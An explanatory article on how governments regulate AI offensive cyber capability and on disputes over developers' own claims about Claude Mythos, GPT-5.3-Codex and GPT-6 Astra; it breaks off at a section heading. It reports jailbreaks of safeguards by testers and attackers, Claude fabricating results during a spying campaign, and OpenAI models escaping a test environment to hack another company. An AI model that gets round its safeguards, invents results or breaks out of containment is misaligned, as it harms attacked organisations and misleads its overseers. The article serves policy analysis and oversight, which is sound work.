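# Government regulation of AI cybersecurity risks and the dispute over developers' own security claims

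## What offensive cyber capability is and who measures it

Government regulation of AI cybersecurity risks covers the laws, executive orders, testing agreements and supervisory warnings with which governments try to limit the use of AI models to break into computer systems. Nearly all of these measures are recent. During 2026, frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) became able to find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Governments learned of this mainly from the companies that sell the models, so officials had to act on claims they could only partly check, made by firms with a large financial stake in them. The policy dispute is therefore as much about whether to believe developers when they say a model is dangerous, or that the danger is under control, as it is about the technology.

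Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to break into or damage computer systems, or to do part of that work, such as finding a single flaw. A headline that a model "can hack" may therefore mean that it solved a small puzzle or that it took over a whole network.

### The stages of an attack

An intruder who wants a company's research files begins with reconnaissance, learning which systems face the internet, what software they run, and who works there. The intruder then needs a way in, such as a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software. The most prized kind is the zero-day, a flaw that the software's maintainer does not yet know about and so cannot have fixed. To use a flaw, the intruder also needs an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Many attackers do not look for new flaws and instead get in through a deceptive email or an old flaw that the company never patched.

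An intruder who breaks into a network often gains only one unimportant machine at first. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, divides what follows into securing the foothold, collecting credentials, gaining higher privileges and moving from system to system until the intruder controls the network. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses an older seven-stage scheme from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The schemes divide the sequence at different points, but in both an attack can fail at any stage, so the hardest stage largely determines how much time and money the whole attack takes. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months, which has kept sophisticated attacks mostly in the hands of well-funded groups. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at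 Google DeepMind, argue that the main cyber risk of frontier AI is a collapse in the time and money attacks require.

Testers can examine a model at most of these stages, though not equally well. The benchmark ExploitBench gives a model a known vulnerability and scores whether it can build a complete exploit. British and American government testers used it in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), and the US standards agency NIST published the assessment as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Other tests cover finding flaws and moving through a network. In 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues criticized evaluators for concentrating on exploitation and neglecting reconnaissance, evading detection and maintaining access to a system, where models also showed promise.

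### Three kinds of test

Question papers and short challenges are the cheapest tests. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the model must find a weakness in a small prepared target and retrieve hidden text. Scores are easy to compare, but the format is now almost too easy for the best models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research institute RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on a set of these challenges. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

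What short challenges leave out is the joining-up. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, from a private company that tests models, describes models that do well on individual tasks and then fail to put them in sequence or to recover from their own errors. (Irregular concludes that task-only tests underestimate the operational risk. On the face of it, hidden failures of this sort would point the other way.)

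Some tests give the model a security objective and a real program or device rather than a prepared target, so any flaw it finds is genuine. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports one such suite, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, against 14%, 15% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top tier. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not be reliable. These tests also don't involve attacking a defended organisation, and when a model finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret because nobody knows what flaws there were to find.

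The test closest to a full attack is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a break-in and testers score its progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built one with 32 steps from reconnaissance to complete takeover, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the range had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

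AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which covers tests on a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months on it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, and its median was about 15 hours, at a cost of $168.

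Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important caveats to the score. AISI had disabled the refusals, classifiers, account checks and monitoring meant to stop misuse of the models. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond. It was small and, unlike most company networks today, had no cloud services. A setup error also let the models begin further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login credentials. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget or a human steering the model might achieve more.

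Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he would not treat the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

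### How fast the measured capability has grown

AISI also estimates how fast models' cyber capability is growing. It measures the length of each of its short challenges by the time a human expert would need, then calculates the length at which a given model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, that was 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models from each period to estimate how long this length takes to double.

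In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raised the implied annual growth from a little under threefold to nearly sixfold. By May 2026, when AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had well exceeded both trends. AISI left open whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

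The highest of these figures are uncertain. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and the two newest models solved nearly all of them. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), because otherwise models succeed too often for the calculation to work. This makes results comparable across models, but the results understate what the models can do.

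However, leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also points to data from METR, a research non-profit, which imply a doubling time of 4.2 months on software tasks. Doubling within months looks well supported, but the evidence is too imprecise to fix the doubling time to a tenth of a month.

No newer doubling time had appeared by December 2026. That month, AISI called progress since April "striking" and said it saw no evidence of the acceleration slowing, according to The Jakarta Post. These statements are judgements rather than measurements. A rate cannot be calculated from results on Zero Energy, because one model never solved it and two others solved it every time.

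### Capability, added capability and harm

It is one claim that a model can perform a cyber task, another that it adds to what attackers can already do, and a third that harm will follow. Zero Energy supports only the first. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* measured added capability by comparing participants who used 2025 AI tools, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with an equal number who worked without them. The differences in completing a whole attack were mostly statistically insignificant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and got the quick successes described above. They conclude that anyone able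 to install the agent can now do what technically trained people with chatbots could not. That conclusion requires a small inference, because the second exercise tested agents rather than novices.

It is less clear how much skilled people gain from AI. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 contest used AI agents, and that the best human team beat the best AI team. Strong teams chose to use agents, so their rankings cannot show how much the agents contributed.

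To cause harm, an attacker must also deal with the model's safeguards, gain initial access to the target, and avoid or outpace the people watching the network, according to AISI, which Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Some of these barriers weaken over time. A developer's safeguards do not bind an open-weight model, and Help Net Security reports that Haigh, in an NCSC post, cited AISI reporting that such models lag the frontier by only four to six months.

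The Jakarta Post mentions separate recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These show that attackers use AI, but measuring how much it added would require knowing how the same attackers would have fared without it. Rules based on capability therefore use what a model can do as a stand-in for how much it adds to attacks, largely because capability is what testers can measure before a model goes on sale.

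The stand-in is also awkward because the same skill serves defence. Finding a flaw takes much the same work whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used models to look for weak settings in their own research platform. Sperisen and colleagues point out that offence-only tests miss this benefit. Once a flaw is known, an intruder may need only one working exploit, whereas a defender has to write a repair and get it installed everywhere, which is why the NCSC now urges organisations to patch within hours. Withholding a model keeps it from attackers and defenders alike. Restricted access, the release of a model or its cyber functions only to vetted users, aims to give defenders a head start.

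### Who does the measuring

Developers are the first to measure a model's offensive cyber capability, and they see more of the evidence than anyone else. A company usually publishes its results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Many developers also set capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which they promise extra precautions; OpenAI's are "High" and "Critical". In a developer self-assessment of this kind, the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold.

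The same goes for safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Astra still did not refuse roughly one request in twelve, and an outsider cannot judge from the percentage how hard the requests were.

AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, is the most prominent public check on such claims. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, some before launch, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI researchers said the Zero Energy findings supported the conclusion that both Astra models met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

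The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. NIST's web page for it now uses another name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The likely reason is a September 2026 presidential order, described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, that directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

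CAISI works through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre's mandate also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This makes it an advocate for the industry it tests, though it doesn't make its measurements wrong.

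Private evaluators such as Irregular and RAND supply much of the remaining evidence, though such evaluators can have their own interests. Booz Allen Hamilton, for example, concludes from its tests that the United States must accelerate AI-driven cyber defence, in which the firm has a commercial stake.

The developer has a larger conflict of interest, because it can profit from both alarming and reassuring claims about its model. A company that calls its model too dangerous for general release also advertises how powerful it is, which can help sell it. Claiming that the model is safe can help clear it for release. Commercially, the best combination is to claim both exceptional ability and excellent safeguards. These incentives do not show that any particular claim is false, but they do mean that a claim needs support from someone who does not profit from it.

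Outside testers can check some of a developer's claims better than others. When AISI's testers watch a model take over a network, they confirm that it has the capability, at least under test conditions. They learn much less when a model fails, since a later version of Mythos Preview completed a range in AISI's tests that an earlier version had failed to complete. Testers also cannot prove that safeguards hold, even after a hundred failed jailbreaks, though one successful jailbreak would disprove the claim. To check a developer's claim that a risk is contained, an outsider would need to see the developer's monitoring records and internal practices as well as its model, and the developer can decline to show them under a voluntary agreement.

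## 2019 to March 2026: early rules and early doubts

People suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their own products long before any model could break into a network. Sceptics still cite the case of GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained to predict the next word in a text, which could write several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and published a much smaller one instead. The company was worried about fake news stories, impersonation and spam rather than hacking.

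That first version was about 8% of the full model's size, according to MIT Technology Review. In May 2019 OpenAI moved to what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one after another while selected research institutions studied the full one. *How to Share Dangerous AI* summarises the progress report that followed. OpenAI's partners had found that the model's output could seem as credible as New York Times articles. However, the company had found no malicious use of the versions already released, and it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. In November 2019 it released the full GPT-2, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

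OpenAI had warned of possible misuse and called the smaller release an experiment, so the lack of visible harm after it released the full model about nine months later does not make the warning dishonest. To sceptics, though, the company had raised an alarm, drawn enormous attention and then released the same model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold it at the time, arguing that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered misuse before release. Because five replications existed, OpenAI's caution can hardly explain why so little went wrong, so the outcome doesn't vindicate the company. Until the groups behind the replications had finished their work, nobody could test the warning without OpenAI's permission.

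### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) required developers of the most powerful models to tell the US government about their training plans, how they protected the models' parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Developers did not have to pass the tests or get permission before releasing a model.

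The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks included "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", as quoted by the Commerce Department agency NTIA. Officials had thus named the central worry of 2026 more than two years earlier. The definition covered models even if they had safeguards. Paul Scharre explained why in an annotated copy of the order from the think tank CNAS (2023): companies train models to refuse dangerous tasks, but others can cheaply train the refusals away.

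Deciding whether a model fits such a definition takes testing and judgement. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical criteria, the order therefore used a simpler trigger of more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A developer can estimate the total in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 400 trillion operations per second would need about 290 days to reach the threshold. The total is hard to dispute, but it measures how much computing went into a model rather than what the model can do. A developer with better methods could get the same hacking ability from less computing and stay under the threshold.

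In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from developers, but President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule. Even if fully implemented, Biden's order would mostly have given officials the results of tests that the companies had designed and run themselves. After the order was rescinded, federal testers had to rely on voluntary agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that Trump's own order of June 2026 also stopped short of licensing, which would prohibit releasing a model without government approval.

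### California's SB 53

With the federal duty gone, the most important American rules came from California, where most of the leading developers are based. The EU's AI Act already placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that he had vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024.

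SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute's definition covers cyberattacks mainly when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, rather than when a person closely directs them. The law largely lets each company decide what to put in its framework, so a cautious company that writes strict rules for itself can face more legal exposure than a careless one.

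Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) lists the types of incident, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Loss of control of a model and theft of its parameters count only if they lead to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts even if no one is injured, but only if it happens outside testing and significantly raises catastrophic risk.

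Because of these limits, no disclosure rule applied when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI later asked California to extend the law to models still in training.

CalMatters notes that the law exempts incident reports from California's public-records act. The same exemption covers the summaries that large developers must send the state every three months about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

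Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators also narrowed some types of incident to cases of actual harm, and exempted false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

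### Anthropic's account of an AI-run spying campaign

In November 2025, six weeks after Newsom signed the law, Anthropic reported what looked like the kind of attack the law was meant to address. The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used the coding agent Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards and succeeded against a small number of the targets. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

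The report described the campaign phase by phase, but Anthropic did not name the victims or publish indicators of compromise. Security companies usually share these traces, such as file fingerprints and network addresses, so that others can search their own systems for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticized the omission and argued that existing defences would probably catch the open-source tools the attackers had used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released open-weight models, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies to get such models regulated out of existence.

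LeCun's employer also had a stake in that argument. The report contained admissions that would be unusual in an advertisement. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. The incident was also a failure of Anthropic's safeguards.

The percentage is the weakest part of the account. A model that sends thousands of requests will do most of the work by volume, even if people make the key decisions, such as whom to attack and when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in. The main later support also came from Anthropic, when Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous capabilities, testified to a House committee in December 2025. A victim could confirm an intrusion, but an outsider would need the records of the attackers' sessions to check how the attackers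 and the model divided the work, and Anthropic did not share those records.

### OpenAI's first "High" rating

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of "High", the company's own warning level for cybersecurity, but expected later models to reach it "in the near future". OpenAI first applied the label on 5 February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, classifies a model's cyber capability as "High" if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do either.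 OpenAI still rated the model "High" as a precaution, because it had passed the warning scores on all three of the company's cyber tests and OpenAI could no longer rule the capability out.

GPT-5.3-Codex improved most clearly on OpenAI's cyber range, where it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It still failed the scenario that required it to evade detection software. The two models performed equally well on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. On the remaining test, CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, the new model scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below "High" because it was not consistent enough, and OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency. The change of rating may therefore have depended on a few attempts.

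An outside evaluator was less impressed. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Irregular found it "materially similar" to the two preceding models and described "High" as a conservative posture. (It ran the older models with different software, so small differences between the scores mean little.)

This looks more like caution than exaggeration, since OpenAI published its doubts along with the rating. But those doubts could easily be lost in public statements. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the model was the first to hit "high", a stronger claim than the one in the system card.

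OpenAI's safeguards included refusals, automated monitoring, and identity checks for people who often used the riskier cyber functions. Testers recruited by the company spent 1,375 hours attacking the automated monitor and found six complete universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole set of forbidden requests. AISI, which had early access, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked on 78% of a test set when allowed up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it expected to detect and ban users who got past the safeguards.

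### The complaint under SB 53

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California law. The group said a "High" cyber rating obliged OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, in case the model acted deceptively, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

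The dispute is over how to read a table in the framework. For "High" cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The neighbouring column describes the risk, and one of its two paragraphs concerns a model that could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argued that the autonomy condition also limits the safeguard requirement, which therefore did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex because, in its view, the model lacked that autonomy. OpenAI conceded in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

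OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose, because misalignment safeguards address the risk in that paragraph, but it is harder to defend based on the wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, described the safeguards as "probably" required long before anyone had a stake in this dispute. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI could also have revised the clause before the release, since the law lets companies change their frameworks.

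OpenAI checked its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that such monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. If the requirement applied, OpenAI had nearly conceded that it had not met it.

OpenAI's factual claim about autonomy was also uncertain, because the company had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitute measures and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and OpenAI wrote in the system card that GPT-5.3-Codex showed "improved long-horizon autonomy" on the cyber range. The scenarios that the model failed in Irregular's tests support OpenAI's claim. Still, OpenAI applied two standards of proof in the same document. It treated the model as dangerous at hacking because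 it could not rule the danger out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. OpenAI already had the safeguards for hacking ready, but if it had also treated the model as having long-range autonomy, it would have needed safeguards that were not ready.

The Midas Project could not sue OpenAI itself, because SB 53 does not let private parties sue over a breach. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by December 2026 it had announced no finding on the February release. In September the Midas Project alleged at least three breaches that year, the latest over GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI again denied breaking the law, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging public nuisance and unfair business practices,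 according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex. Ten months after the Midas Project's complaint, no court had publicly ruled on whether a company may decide what its own framework means after releasing a model.

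## April 2026: Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos and what outsiders could check

On 7 April 2026, two months after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to put on general sale. It gave roughly 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before comparable models became common. Anthropic was accused of overstating the danger, the opposite of the complaint against OpenAI.

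Sceptics drew the obvious parallel with GPT-2. OpenAI's fears in 2019 were about future misuse, but much of what Anthropic claimed could be checked, because the people who maintain software can look for themselves whether a flaw exists. In April, though, only a few outsiders were in a position to do so.

### What Anthropic claimed on 7 April

Anthropic announced that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days "in every major operating system and every major web browser", as well as in other important programs, and that many were critical. The company's researchers published the details the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The paper supports reading the claim as thousands of flaws in total, with at least one in each major system, rather than thousands in each.

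Anthropic described three of the flaws at length. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let a remote attacker crash machines running it. Another had been in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on, for 16 years. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, let anyone on the internet take full control of a server that used a particular file-sharing service. The model also wrote the exploit for the FreeBSD flaw, with no human help after the initial request.

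The three differ a good deal in seriousness. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn the FFmpeg flaw into a working attack. On Linux, the model found flaws that a remote attacker could trigger, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit. The Linux exploits that did work let someone who already had an ordinary account take over the machine.

The researchers gave copies of the model a program's source code in an isolated environment, asked each copy to look for a vulnerability in a different file, and had a final copy judge whether each report was real and worth pursuing. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the crash. The run that found the crash cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers without formal security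 training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

Outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for most of these claims. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues gave no technical details for any of the browser exploits, because none of the flaws had a patch. Their wording on operating systems also varies. The post's opening refers to exploits in "every" major operating system, while a later passage, after the sections on FreeBSD and Linux, mentions exploits for "most other" major ones.

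As a partial remedy, Anthropic printed a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document, for each of more than a dozen unpublished reports and exploits. Nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, or by 20 August for flaws reported on the day of the announcement. Carlini and colleagues conceded that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents and that the file could even be empty. The method prevents a company from inventing its evidence afterwards, but Anthropic used it for only a tiny fraction of the thousands of flaws it claimed to have found.

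### From 198 reviews to thousands of flaws

Anthropic extrapolated its figure of "thousands" from a small sample. It hired security contractors to check the model's reports before sending them to maintainers. By 7 April they had reviewed 198 reports, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if these results held for the remaining reports, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. Contractors had therefore not yet read most of the reports behind the figure, which the model had written and rated itself.

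A sample of 198 reports is large enough. If Anthropic had drawn them at random, the standard error of the agreement rate would be √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 198), or 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval, about two standard errors either side, would run from roughly 85% to 93%. The contractors could then expect to agree with about 2,550 to 2,790 of the ratings in a further 3,000 reports, for example.

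That interval accounts only for random sampling error, and nothing in the post suggests that the 198 reports were chosen at random. Carlini and colleagues describe sorting all the findings and sending the most severe to the contractors. If the 198 were drawn from those, the 89% applies only to the most severe findings. Disagreement seems more likely among the middling reports that nobody had reviewed, because a flaw that gives an attacker control of a whole server is easy to recognise as critical. The bias could also run the other way, since contractors can only lower the rating of a top-rated report. Without knowing how Anthropic chose the 198, a reader cannot tell which effect was larger, and a bigger sample chosen in the same way would not help.

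Anthropic could have run a better test at the time by drawing 200 reports at random from the whole collection, having the contractors grade them, and publishing the totals, including the number the contractors rejected outright. Attackers would have learned nothing from this, because the totals would not have included product names.

### What a missing false-alarm rate hides

The security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie also complained that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel" without disclosing how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. Their essay, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, appeared on Schneier on Security ten days after the announcement.

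A tool with a long list of real discoveries can still be nearly useless if most of its reports are wrong. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), one of which has a flaw. A tool that always catches the flaw, but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions, produces about 51 reports that someone must read, and 50 of them are wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that until recently, open-source projects knew AI bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop" that was easy to generate and slow to check.

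Anthropic had a good way to show that one large class of flaws was real. The vulnerabilities in the post mostly involve errors in how a program handles memory, which standard tools can detect automatically when they occur. A report that includes a reproducible crash of this kind is almost certainly real. Carlini and colleagues reported no false positives so far in FFmpeg, and Mozilla had confirmed all 112 bugs that Anthropic sent it from an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6. The contractors' 98% figure also suggests that few of the 198 reports were worthless.

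The answer does not extend to logic flaws, where a program runs exactly as written but lets in someone it should keep out. No automatic tool can confirm these flaws, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their near-perfect check did not work for them. They still reported a large number of logic flaws in web applications. The false-alarm rate would have been most informative here, but it cannot be calculated from the contractors' figures because the contractors saw only reports that a copy of the model had already filtered.

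### The 181 Firefox exploits

In the most widely repeated comparison, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Anthropic described the test in the model's system card. Testers gave the model 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla had since fixed in version 148. They ran five trials per category, 250 in all. In each trial, the model had to choose a promising crash and build an exploit that could run its own code and copy a secret file. It received half marks for a controlled crash. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites, in a test setup without the sandbox that normally confines it. An attacker would also have to escape the sandbox to take over a user's computer.

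On 250 trials, 181 full successes make 72.4%, and a further 29 partial ones bring the total to 84%. Anthropic then noticed that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. It repeated the test without them. Charts in the system card give the results, and *Section 3*, a published summary of the card's cyber chapter, reads off the values:

| Model | Full or partial success, all bugs | Full or partial success, without the two bugs | Full success, without the two bugs |
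|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 7.6% | about 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 85.2% | 4.4% |

Mythos Preview's full success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, or about 11 runs in 250, while the combined rate barely changed. The model still got partial control of the program in most runs but could rarely turn that into a complete exploit.

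flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, argues that the drop "kills the finding". It does disprove one reading, that the model built 181 different attacks. The 181 are mostly repeat performances with two bugs, and Anthropic counted four distinct bugs that Mythos Preview could exploit, against one for Opus 4.6. But reliability is worth having too. An attacker needs only one good bug, and a model that picks out the best of 50 candidates and exploits it in most attempts is far more useful than one that succeeds twice in several hundred.

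Nearly all of Mythos's successful Firefox exploits used the same two bugs. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card but not beside the headline figure. Opus 4.6, not Mythos, had found the crashes, and none of the exploits had to get past the sandbox. A stronger version of the claim spread, and even Schneier and Lie wrote that Mythos had turned vulnerabilities it found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks.

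Carlini and colleagues also described attacks on complete browsers, including a web page that could take control of a visitor's operating system. These attacks would be much stronger evidence of danger, but Anthropic could not publish the exploits, and its staff had worked with the model to make some of them more severe.

### Whether cheaper models could have found the same flaws

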